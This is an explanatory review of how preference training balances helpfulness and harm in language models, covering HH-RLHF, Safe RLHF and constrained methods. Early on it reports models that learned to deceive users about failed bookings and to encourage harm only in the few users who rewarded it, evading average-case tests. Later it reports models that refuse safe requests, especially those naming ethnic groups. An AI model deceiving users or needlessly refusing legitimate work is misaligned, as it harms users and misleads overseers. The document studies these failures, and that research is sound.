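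Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had already studied a more extreme case with simulated users. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a method related to DPO that learns from single answers marked as good or bad. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something destructive, such as take drugs, and approved of answers that encouraged them. In another, a booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Within a few rounds of training, the model had learned to encourage the destructive behaviour and to tell users that their failed bookings had succeeded.

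The model could also learn to treat users differently. In one version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background information and gave them that encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. An average over all users would hardly show the problem, and standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change.

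To reduce harmful behaviour, Williams and colleagues mixed HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF into the training data. This barely helped in the therapy setting, even when these datasets made up as much as 75% of the total, but it improved scores on the standard tests, which could give a developer false confidence. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This worked better in some settings, but the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking users out of their trips instead.

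These results show that even a small number of users who reward harm can affect a model's safety. They don't measure how often real users would reward harm, because the researchers designed the simulated users to do so.

Meta has since experimented with real user signals in its social chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation or react with a thumbs-up, among other signals. These signals remained noisy after extensive filtering, so the main reward came from trained annotators, who ranked answers by how engaging they were. The team used predictions of continued conversation and thumbs-up reactions only to select generated answers for further training, and calls the effective use of such signals in reinforcement learning an open question. Seven of the eight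 versions released to the public increased engagement, but that isn't evidence about safety.

### How strongly people prefer agreement

Users prefer agreeable answers less strongly than the GPT-4o case might suggest. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how far answers agreed with users' claims and whether those claims were valid. The share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer exceeded the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Ties were the most common result in all three, and much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right.

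However, the preference was stronger than average in some of the cases where agreement could do harm. When a user made an invalid claim about morality or a personal relationship, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, compared with 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. In Chatbot Arena, the difference was also larger in high-stakes conversations (16.3 points) than in low-stakes ones (7.8). Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that human feedback does not generally teach flattery, but that particular combinations of users, claims and instructions to raters can. Developers would therefore have more reason to worry about training on Chatbot Arena votes than on Community Alignment.

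AI judges can introduce a similar bias. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose values that seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement, such as empathy and supportiveness, and had the judge reward a small Llama model for showing them. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was about 3 points higher than when the scoring instructions played those values down.

### When preference training improves safety

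Preference training can also improve some aspects of safety while making others worse. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters on HH-RLHF. The models are old and weak by current standards, but the study measured them separately at each stage, before this training, after fine-tuning on the preferred answers, and again after either DPO or reinforcement learning with a reward model.

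The models improved most clearly at recognising immoral actions. They originally failed to identify 56.8% of them as wrong, but this fell to 38.3% after reinforcement learning and 40.3% after DPO. But agreement with stereotypes rose from less than 0.4 to more than 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy on a test of truthfulness fell by an average of 25%, and leaks of private information increased by 12%. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers, before the models had learned from any comparisons, caused most of the decline on stereotypes and truthfulness, while the increase in privacy leaks came mainly from learning from the comparisons.

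The improvement in ethics may partly reflect a greater tendency to say yes rather than better moral judgement. Every action in the ethics test was wrong, and the researchers asked whether it was against human morality, so a model could get a perfect score by always saying yes. In the stereotype test, they asked whether the model agreed with a biased statement, so "yes" was the bad answer. A model that became more inclined to say yes would do better on the ethics test and worse on the stereotype test, as these models did.

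Toxicity hardly changed overall, partly because of the training data. An automated detector rated 5.7% of the preferred answers as highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the dispreferred ones. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers taught the models some toxic language, and training on the comparisons then made them use it less.

Shapira and colleagues found more direct evidence that the same procedure can help or harm. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one, and had public reward models score 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The answers that agreed had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the model more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured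 agreement and less sycophantic where it favoured correction.

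## Can one overall judgement or score cover both?

A developer can combine helpfulness and safety by asking raters for one overall ranking, or by collecting two scores and adding them. Either method can make a model more helpful and safer, but in direct comparisons both did worse than a method that kept the two judgements separate and adjusted the balance between them during training. Some of the conflict researchers have found between helpfulness and safety comes from how developers collected their data.

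### One ranking for everything

The simplest approach is to let raters weigh helpfulness against harm themselves. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reproduces part of the guidelines for the final evaluation, in which OpenAI warned raters that they might have to trade off helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. If two answers were about equally helpful but harmful in different ways, raters had to decide which was more likely to hurt an end user, and call a tie if the task didn't make this clear.

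An overall judgement depends on what the developer tells raters to prioritise. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) notes that OpenAI had its raters put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The same rater could therefore rank the same two answers differently at the two stages.

Raters can also disagree about how to weigh helpfulness against harm. Suppose answer A is two points more helpful than answer B but one point more harmful. A rater who gives harm and helpfulness equal weight will pick A, while a rater who gives harm three times the weight will pick B. Even if they agree exactly on how helpful and harmful each answer is, the data will contain one vote for each answer, as if the two were equally good.

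### Anthropic's helpful and harmless data

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic built HH-RLHF. The researchers asked a different question in each of two kinds of conversation, then trained one reward model on all the answers.

For the helpfulness half, crowdworkers asked a model for help with any task involving text. At each turn they saw two answers and picked the more helpful and honest one. For the harmlessness half, they tried to provoke the model, for example into helping plan a bank robbery, and picked the *more harmful* answer. The other answer counted as the preferred one in training. The main dataset has about 96,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. Crowdworkers used their own ideas of what was helpful or harmful, and in a later check Anthropic's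 researchers agreed with only about 63% of their choices.

Each pair of answers was judged for either helpfulness or harmlessness, but not both, so nobody can count the pairs on which the two judgements conflict. Bai and colleagues instead trained reward models on one set of comparisons and tested them on the other, where both kinds of model did far worse than chance. Models trained on helpfulness tended to give the higher score to the more harmful answer to a provocative prompt, and models trained on harmlessness tended to give it to the less helpful answer to an ordinary request.

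Reward models trained on both halves did much better, and larger ones were less sensitive to how the data was mixed. Bai and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones. A reward model that can do this can give high scores to both a full answer about cooking and a refusal to plan a robbery, with less compromise between the two.

Many of the policies trained on these scores had a different problem early on, giving the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had trained too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A model can probably score well on provocative prompts by saying "I can't answer that", which is easier to learn than giving a good answer.

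The collection method made this worse. Each conversation continued from the more harmful answer, so after the first turn the data contained little guidance on responding well to harmful requests. Bai and colleagues wanted a model that could act like a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps talking the user out of it. They advised other researchers to have raters choose the better answer instead. But crowdworkers who had to provoke harm while picking the least harmful answer sometimes got confused and made mistakes. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

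Anthropic's follow-up paper later that year, *Constitutional AI*, adds that crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful prompts. After one objectionable question, the model could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. Bai and colleagues expected some conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness to remain even with better data.

### What the harmlessness half contains

In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read about 4,200 of the 42,000 conversations labelled as the more harmless option in HH-RLHF and sorted them into three groups.

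| Kind of conversation | Share |
|---|---|
| Acceptable: the model refuses for safety reasons or explains why the subject is harmful | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful: the model misunderstands, repeats the question or writes nonsense | 44.5% |
| Harmful: the model answers the harmful request or expresses a harmful opinion | 43.7% |

Fewer than one in eight of the preferred conversations is an example a developer would want the model to learn from. A crowdworker who had to choose between nonsense and a racist answer could reasonably mark the racist one as more harmful, but training then treats the nonsense as an example to follow.

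The harmful share is much higher than the 6.6% of preferred HH-RLHF answers that GPT-4o-mini classified as unsafe in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*. If GPT-4o-mini checked both parts of the dataset, the comparable figure from the audit would be about 12%, because the helpfulness part makes up about 73% of the data. GPT-4o-mini may have been more lenient than the auditors. The remaining difference may also arise because the auditors labelled conversations, which can include harmful answers from earlier turns. The auditors labelled each conversation only once, so their agreement with one another cannot be measured.

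The prompts also vary widely in seriousness. Some crowdworkers asked about violent crime, while one asked what the model would write with alphabet soup. The dataset doesn't record how serious each prompt is, so training gives both kinds of pair the same weight.

### What models learn from the data

Chehbouni and colleagues tested what this data teaches by using DPO to train three older models that had not had extensive safety training. After training on the helpfulness half alone, the models refused at most 1.4% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest and almost none of the safe ones. The table shows how often they refused after training on both halves, and after training on a version that left out every prompt mentioning one of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young".

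| Model | Safe prompts refused, full data | Unsafe prompts refused, full data | Safe prompts refused, filtered data | Unsafe prompts refused, filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 33.7% | 61.2% | 23.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 16.0% | 44.2% | 17.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | 26.0% | 62.5% | 21.4% | 59.3% |

Training on the harmlessness half made all three models refuse far more unsafe prompts, but also many safe ones. Some of these may not have been real refusals, because the researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", and the models had also become more likely to apologise for not understanding the question. That is to be expected when so many of the preferred answers in the data are failures.

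Whether GPT-2 refused a safe question also depended on whom the question mentioned. After training on the full data, it refused 92% of safe questions that named African Americans and 88% of those that named Hispanic people, compared with 30% of those that used "young" and 20% of those that used "older". Terms such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmlessness half of the data, while "young" and "old" appear more often in the helpfulness half. The model seems to have learned to treat some identity terms as signs of a harmful request.

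Filtering out the identity terms reduced refusals of safe questions for almost every group, which supports this explanation. But it didn't make the models better at distinguishing safe prompts from unsafe ones in general. GPT-2 refused unsafe prompts 27.5 percentage points more often than safe ones with the full data, and 26.0 points more often with the filtered data. Chehbouni and colleagues built the filtered version to test the effect of identity terms, not as an improved dataset.

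These models are small by current standards. Bai and colleagues found that larger reward models handled the mixture better, so a modern model might not learn such a crude association.

### Does the conflict come from the requests or the data?

Chehbouni and colleagues also surveyed 100 of the most relevant papers that cite Bai and colleagues. About half mention a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, or an "alignment tax", as a consequence of making models safer. Bai and colleagues had warned that their data collection was partly responsible for the trade-off, but according to the audit, later writers left out this caveat and treated the trade-off as inevitable.

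One way to separate the two explanations is to ask whether a refusal prevents any harm. When someone asks for step-by-step instructions for murder, no answer can both provide them and be harmless, and better data won't change that. But when a model refuses a safe question because the question names an ethnic group, the refusal makes nobody safer, so the loss of a useful answer comes from the training.

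The below-chance results probably reflect both causes. A reward model trained on helpfulness gives harmful answers to provocative prompts higher scores because those answers do more of what the user asked, so the conflict comes from the requests themselves. That explanation fits less well when a model trained on harmlessness gives higher scores to worse answers to ordinary requests, since most of these requests involve little harm to avoid. The model more likely learned to do this from data in which evasive or broken answers often won.

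Chehbouni and colleagues argue that utility and safety are not inherently contradictory. Whether that holds depends on how "helpful" is defined. If a good assistant is one that behaves appropriately, a refusal can be the most helpful answer. Under the narrower BeaverTails definition, helpfulness and safety will sometimes conflict however carefully a developer collects the data.

*Equilibrate RLHF* (2025) similarly argues that earlier attempts to balance the two goals overlooked the role of the safety data. But researchers still use HH-RLHF. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) combines the dataset's two halves and calls it a standard benchmark. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) also uses HH-RLHF, although the paper notes that raters selected the more harmful answers.

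### One question or two

Dai and colleagues compared an overall ranking with separate ones by having crowdworkers give a single preference for each pair of answers from the first round of Safe RLHF. The bottom row of the table corrects their figures for the 50% agreement expected by chance.

| | One overall question | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between crowdworkers | 61.65% | 69.00% | 66.53% |
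| Corrected for chance | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.33 |

In quality checks, the research team accepted at least 90% of crowdworkers' separate judgements of helpfulness and harm, but fewer than 80% of their overall judgements. One would expect this gap if people weigh helpfulness and harm differently.

The advantage of separate rankings for agreement between crowdworkers is less certain than it looks. The BeaverTails crowdworkers also ranked helpfulness and harmlessness separately, but they agreed only about as often as the crowdworkers here did on the single question. Their two agreement rates average exactly 61.65%, the same as the single-question rate. The match may be a coincidence, but it is a reason to check the single-question figure before relying on it.

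The rule that a safe answer must rank above an unsafe one may also have raised agreement on harmlessness. If crowdworkers in the first round agreed on every pair of one safe and one unsafe answer, they agreed on only about 60% of the other pairs.

Asking separate questions doesn't remove other sources of disagreement. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters often interpret identical questions differently or form an opinion on the spot. When they removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts.

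Dai and colleagues then trained a policy on the overall preferences with ordinary RLHF. The policy became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. In BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues report figures for a similar experiment, which used GPT-4 to compare each trained model's answers with those of the original Alpaca-7B.

| Training | Win rate on helpfulness | Win rate on harmlessness |
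|---|---|---|
| One mixed ranking, ordinary RLHF | 65.1% | 68.6% |
| Separate rankings, Safe RLHF | 85.6% | 82.6% |
| Separate helpfulness ranking, harm classifiers (highest score) | 74.0% | 64.5% |
| Separate helpfulness ranking, harm classifiers (average score) | 69.4% | 59.1% |

Ji and colleagues take the difference between the top two rows as evidence for separating the judgements. But Safe RLHF also differs from ordinary RLHF in its training algorithm and its use of safety labels, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of asking two questions. The bottom two rows suggest that separation isn't enough. Those models also separated helpfulness from safety, but they measured harm with fourteen classifiers instead of a cost model trained on rankings. Both did worse on harmlessness than the model trained on one mixed ranking.

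The difference was smaller in PKU-SafeRLHF, where Ji and colleagues trained three generations of Alpaca on either the overall preferences or the separate ones. Again, only training on the separate preferences used the Safe RLHF algorithm.

| Model | Helpfulness, one ranking | Helpfulness, two rankings | Harmlessness, one ranking | Harmlessness, two rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 1 | 81.4% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
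| Alpaca 2 | 84.3% | 87.4% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca 3 | 82.5% | 87.8% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

These are also win rates against the original models. Training on two rankings did better throughout, but its advantage on harmlessness was only 0.4 to 5.7 points, compared with 14 points in BeaverTails. Training on the single ranking from PKU-SafeRLHF also beat training on the two rankings from BeaverTails, on both measures and for all three models. Data quality may therefore matter at least as much as the number of questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) still lists the comparison between simple preferences and feedback on several qualities as an open question.

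### Adding two scores with a fixed weight

A developer with separate scores for helpfulness and safety, as Meta had for Llama 2, still has to combine them to train one policy. The simplest way is to subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward:

$$R_\nu(x,y) = R(x,y) - \nu\, C(x,y).$$

$R$ is the reward model's score for helpfulness, and $C$ is the cost model's score for harm. The weight $\nu$ sets how many points of $R$ the developer will give up to lower $C$ by one point. The developer chooses $\nu$ before training and uses the combined score in ordinary RLHF.

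Dai and colleagues tried seven weights: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The two lowest favoured helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and the three highest did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still improved the models less than Safe RLHF, which adjusts the weight during training. GPT-4 judged these comparisons too. Since it tends to rate harmful answers as unhelpful, it may have underestimated the helpfulness of the models trained with low weights.

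An invented example shows why one weight may not suit every prompt. Negative costs mean that an answer is safe.

| Request | Answer | Reward | Cost | Score if $\nu = 1$ | Score if $\nu = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to shoplift | Instructions | 3 | 2 | 1 | −3 |
| How to shoplift | Refusal | 0 | −2 | 2 | 6 |
| How to forge a prescription | Instructions | 6 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| How to forge a prescription | Refusal | 0 | −2 | 2 | 6 |
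| How to kill a computer process | Full answer | 4 | −1 | 5 | 7 |
| How to kill a computer process | Refusal | 0 | −3 | 3 | 9 |

With a weight of 1, the refusal scores higher for shoplifting, but the instructions score higher for forgery because they gain more in helpfulness than they lose in safety. If the reference model gave the two forgery answers equally often, the best policy with $\beta = 1$ would give the instructions 95% of the time. It would also give the shoplifting instructions 27% of the time, even though the refusal has the higher score.

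Raising the weight to 3 makes the refusal win for forgery, but also for the harmless computer question. No fixed weight gets both right, because the forgery refusal wins only if the weight is above 2 and the full answer about the computer wins only if it is below 2.

The weighted sum also doesn't use the cost model's zero point, because only differences between answers to the same prompt affect training. The policy therefore gets more reward for making a safe answer less harmful, which is why the refusal can win on the computer question. A developer could avoid this by counting only costs above zero. In the example, any weight above 6 would then pick the right answer all three times. But this relies on the cost model putting each answer on the correct side of zero, and in the second and third rounds of Safe RLHF it got about 15% of the safety labels wrong.

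### The case for weighted scores

A weighted sum is easy to use because it works with an ordinary RLHF algorithm and adds only one number to tune. It also makes the balance between helpfulness and safety explicit, so a developer who finds a model too cautious can lower the weight on safety and train again. With a single overall ranking, the labels already reflect how raters balanced the two, and changing that balance means collecting new labels.

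None of the seven weights Dai and colleagues tried was between 2 and 5, so a fixed weight in that range could still do as well as Safe RLHF. The choice of weight may also matter less for larger models. Bai and colleagues tested a related weighting, multiplying the harmlessness part of the reward model's training loss by between 1 and 10. Going from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. Average accuracy across helpfulness and harmlessness was higher with a weight of 2 or 3 than with 1.

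Other methods let the developer change the balance after training. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) trains a separate model for each preference with DPO, then combines them using *task arithmetic*, which treats the difference between two models' parameters as a change that a developer can scale and add to a model. In the paper's tests, the combined model was more helpful than the alternatives and about as harmless. It also refused less often than models trained with Safe RLHF or with reward soups, an earlier method that averages the parameters of models trained on different rewards. Training was more than four times faster than with either method.

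The developer can adjust the combined model for different users without retraining it. But each setting applies to all of a user's prompts, so turning up helpfulness to avoid needless refusals may also make the model more willing to help with harmful requests.

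## How does a safety constraint combine the two?

Training with a safety constraint makes the policy as helpful as possible while keeping harm within a set limit. Safe RLHF, the best-known method of this kind, cut the share of a small model's answers that were harmful from 53% to 2% and made the model more helpful. But its limit applies to average harm, so a policy can stay within it and still give many unsafe answers. Later versions try to address this problem, to prove that a model meets its limit, or to avoid reinforcement learning.

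### A limit on average harm

A developer who uses a fixed weighted sum has to decide in advance how much helpfulness to give up for a point of safety. With a constraint, the developer decides how much harm to allow, and training finds the weight. Dai and colleagues started from the strictest form of this idea:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x,y) \le 0 \ \text{ for every prompt } x \text{ and answer } y.$$

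$R$ is the reward model's score for helpfulness and $C$ is the cost model's score for harm, as in the weighted sum. $C$ should be above zero only for unsafe answers.

Reinforcement learning works with averages over sampled answers and can't easily enforce a rule on every answer a policy might give. Dai and colleagues therefore replaced the rule with a limit $L$ on the average cost:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] \le L.$$

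They set $L$ to 0 in the first round of training and to −3 in the next two, and kept the usual KL penalty.

### How zero becomes the boundary

Rankings have no zero point, so the cost model also needs the safety labels. For a pair in which annotators ranked $y_1$ as more harmful than $y_2$, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\log\sigma\big(C(y_1) - C(y_2)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_1\, C(y_1)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_2\, C(y_2)\big),$$

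where $s$ is +1 for an answer labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The ranking term pushes the cost of the more harmful answer above that of the other. The two label terms push the cost of an unsafe answer above zero and that of a safe answer below it.

Suppose an unsafe answer has a cost of 2 and a safe one has a cost of −2. The ranking term is then 0.02 and each label term is 0.13, for a total loss of 0.27. If both costs rise by 3, to 5 and 1, the ranking term stays the same because the difference is still 4. But the safe answer now has a positive cost, so the total loss rises to 1.34. Dai and colleagues point out that the label terms are also Bradley–Terry comparisons, each between an answer and an imaginary one on the border of safety, with a cost of 0.

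| Accuracy on test data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, helpfulness preferences | 78.1% | 75.7% | 77.3% |
| Cost model, harmlessness rankings | 74.5% | 76.1% | 74.2% |
| Cost model, safety labels | 95.6% | 84.5% | 85.9% |

The safety labels seem to have helped the model learn the rankings too, since the version trained on rankings alone did five points worse on them in the first round. The 85.9% for safety labels in the third round is less impressive because about 89% of the answers in that round's pairs were safe. A model that called every answer safe would have done slightly better, unless the test data were more evenly balanced.

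### How the multiplier changes

To train within the limit, Dai and colleagues use a Lagrange multiplier, a standard tool for optimising one quantity while limiting another. The policy learns to maximise $R - \lambda C$, where the multiplier $\lambda$ is a weight that changes during training. After each step they estimate the average cost of the policy's recent answers, $\bar{C}$, and update the weight:

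$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda\, e^{\alpha \lambda (\bar{C} - L)}.$$

The multiplier rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how fast it changes. The table shows three updates with invented costs, a limit of 0 and $\alpha = 0.1$, which is larger than the 0.01 and 0.04 that Dai and colleagues used. The last two columns apply the current multiplier to the earlier forged-prescription example, where the instructions have a reward of 6 and a cost of 1, and the refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −2.

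| | Average cost | Multiplier | Score of the instructions | Score of the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1.00 | 5.00 | 2.00 |
| First update | +4 | 1.49 | 4.51 | 2.98 |
| Second update | +2 | 2.01 | 3.99 | 4.02 |
| Third update | −1.5 | 1.49 | 4.51 | 2.97 |

After the second update, the refusal scores slightly higher than the instructions. After the third, the instructions score higher again, because the average harm over all prompts has dropped below the limit and the penalty has therefore shrunk. Forging a prescription is still as harmful as before.

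The multiplier also appears in the exponent, so it changes slowly when it is small. From a starting value of 0.1, an average cost of +4 would raise it only to 0.104. A policy that has been safe for a long time could therefore become unsafe for a while before the penalty grows large enough to correct it.

If the multiplier settles at some value, the best policy is the one a weighted sum would have produced with that value as its fixed weight. The constraint saves the developer from searching for the weight, but it still applies the same weight to every prompt. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) extends the method to several limits, each with its own multiplier, and aims to guarantee that the final policy converges to the solution. Without that guarantee, the policy and the multipliers can keep changing in response to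 each other without settling.

### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

Dai and colleagues put Alpaca-7B through three rounds of data collection and training, producing Beaver-v1, v2 and v3. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca's answers to the test prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's.

Helpfulness improved as well. In head-to-head comparisons, human raters put Beaver-v3 364 Elo points above Alpaca for helpfulness and 238 above it for harmlessness, equivalent to expected win rates of about 89% and 80%. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gaps were 245 points for helpfulness and 268 for harmlessness.

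The test prompts came from the fourteen harm categories, public datasets and the researchers' own attacks, so the gain in helpfulness may not carry over to everyday requests. The attacks also exposed weaknesses that ordinary questions had missed. For example, Beaver-v1 wrote a Python program that used race to decide whether someone would make a good government official, although the researchers say it would not have given a harmful answer if asked for such a judgement directly. Beaver-v3 refused to write the program.

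These results are from 2023, on a model that was weak even then. They show that the method can make an unsafe model much safer, but applying it to a model that is already fairly safe is a different problem.

### Safe on average

Suppose 90% of a policy's answers have a safety cost of −2 and 10% have a cost of +10. The average is −0.8, so the policy meets an average-cost limit of 0 even though one answer in ten is unsafe. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation", because very safe answers offset unsafe ones.

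They tested the limit on average cost by further training a model that was already below it, although nearly half of the model's answers were unsafe. The training did not make the model safer. A Safe RLHF model they evaluated had the same problem. Its average cost was −12.5, but its cost model still scored 9.4% of its answers as unsafe.

Dai and colleagues knew that limiting the average cost was weaker than applying a rule to every answer, and they made the limit adjustable so that developers could be stricter. A limit of −3 would rule out the policy in the example. But the policy could meet that limit by making its refusals more emphatic, which would lower their cost. If the safe answers had a cost of −6 instead of −2, the average would fall to −4.4, and one answer in ten would still be unsafe. A limit on the average therefore cannot cap the share of unsafe answers if the cost of safe answers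 can keep falling.

Researchers still use a limit on the average cost. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as the standard form of the problem when testing a new algorithm. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), a method called RAD instead constrains the whole distribution of costs, using optimal transport, a mathematical way of comparing distributions.

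### Counting only the unsafe answers

Peng and colleagues' solution, rectified policy optimisation, replaces every negative cost with zero before averaging. In the example, the safe answers then count as 0 and the unsafe tenth count as 10 each, so the average is +1. The penalty continues until no unsafe answers remain.

During training, the method sorts each batch of answers by the sign of their cost. Safe answers affect the policy only through their helpfulness, so they get no extra credit for being more cautious. Unsafe answers also carry a penalty, whose weight can only rise.

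The researchers prove that this is equivalent to requiring every answer to be safe, provided the weight can grow without limit. In practice they cap the weight, so the best policy still gives unsafe answers some probability. With a weight of 10 and $\beta = 1$, if the reference model gave the two forgery answers equally often, the best policy would still provide the instructions about 1.8% of the time.

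The table compares the method with Safe RLHF and with stepwise alignment (SACPO), a DPO method explained below.

| Starting model | Training | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 44.0% | 23.7% | |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | 80.7% | 59.5% | −0.19 |
| Alpaca-7B | Rectified | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
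| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 41.6% | 22.0% | |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SACPO | 53.7% | 25.0% | +2.90 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Rectified | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

Rectified training produced the safest model in each case. The cost model's figures probably overstate how safe the rectified models are, because the researchers used the same cost model for training and evaluation. GPT-4 judged mostly different prompts, so its lower percentages don't directly measure the cost model's errors. But GPT-4 still rated more than a quarter of the rectified models' answers unsafe, although the method is designed to make every answer safe.

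### A high-confidence test

A model can exceed even an average limit on new prompts, because a developer estimates the average from a sample. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a test before release. They set aside some prompts and train the model on the rest under a deliberately pessimistic limit. They then score the model's answers to the reserved prompts and calculate an upper bound on its true average cost. The algorithm returns the model if the bound is within the limit, and "No Solution Found" otherwise.

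The algorithm is guaranteed to have no more than, say, a 10% chance of returning a model whose average cost exceeds the limit. This guarantee assumes that the sample average is roughly normally distributed, which is reasonable for a large sample, and that users' prompts resemble the test prompts. The researchers acknowledge that attackers could break the second assumption by changing their wording.

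The test doesn't solve the problem with averages. The policy in the earlier example, with costs of −2 and +10, would have an upper bound of about −0.73 on 4,000 test prompts at 90% confidence, so it would pass comfortably. Testing on more prompts would only make the developer more certain that the average was −0.8.

A more serious weakness is that Chittepu and colleagues train their cost model on rankings alone. Without the label terms, nothing in the loss ties a cost of zero to the boundary between safe and unsafe answers, so proving that the average cost is below zero doesn't clearly show that the answers are safe. When Dai and colleagues trained a cost model this way, it could barely distinguish safe answers from unsafe ones.

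In 30 trials with a small Qwen model, the algorithm never returned a model that exceeded the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 trials without a failure would happen only about 4% of the time, so the result supports the statistical guarantee. When GPT-4 compared answers to 100 prompts, a Llama 3.2 model trained this way beat its Safe RLHF counterpart on harmlessness 46% of the time and lost 29%. On helpfulness, it won 55% of the time and lost 30%.

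### A fixed penalty with a certificate

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the changing multiplier with a large fixed penalty that applies only while the average cost is above the limit. Their formula resembles Peng and colleagues', but it averages the costs before removing negative values. In the 90/10 example, the average is −0.8, so no penalty applies. Pandit and colleagues say their method enforces safety "in expectation (not per-sample)", and argue that applying the limit to each answer would make training brittle.

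Their theorem states that the best policy exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$ if the penalty weight is at least $R_{\max}/\epsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest size of a reward. With rewards of up to 10 and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this guarantee requires a weight of at least 100. The proof assumes that the average reward is never negative. If rewards can range from −10 to 10, as the theorem allows, the weight has to be twice as large.

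Pandit and colleagues chose a moderate weight by trial and error, so the theorem doesn't certify the models they tested. A weight of 30 moved all the plotted answers into the safe region but made many of them much less helpful.

Safety can also be checked when the model is in use. The model writes several candidate answers, and the system picks the one with the highest reward after subtracting a penalty for that answer's cost. This check applies to single answers, but its safety guarantee holds only if at least one candidate is safe and the cost model scores it correctly. With ten candidates, more than 90% of the chosen answers were safe, compared with 60% for Safe RLHF.

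Pandit and colleagues train their cost model on safety labels alone, the opposite of Chittepu and colleagues' choice. They argue that comparisons can push a safe answer's cost above zero when annotators rank it as slightly more harmful than another safe answer. In their worked example, five answers produce ten comparisons but only five labels, and the comparisons outweigh the labels.

However, the loss published by Dai and colleagues includes the labels of both answers in every comparison, so comparisons can't outnumber labels in this way. In the example, one safe answer has a fixed cost of −0.9. If the other safe answer gets one label term for each comparison, the loss is lowest when its cost is −0.45, which is on the correct side of zero.

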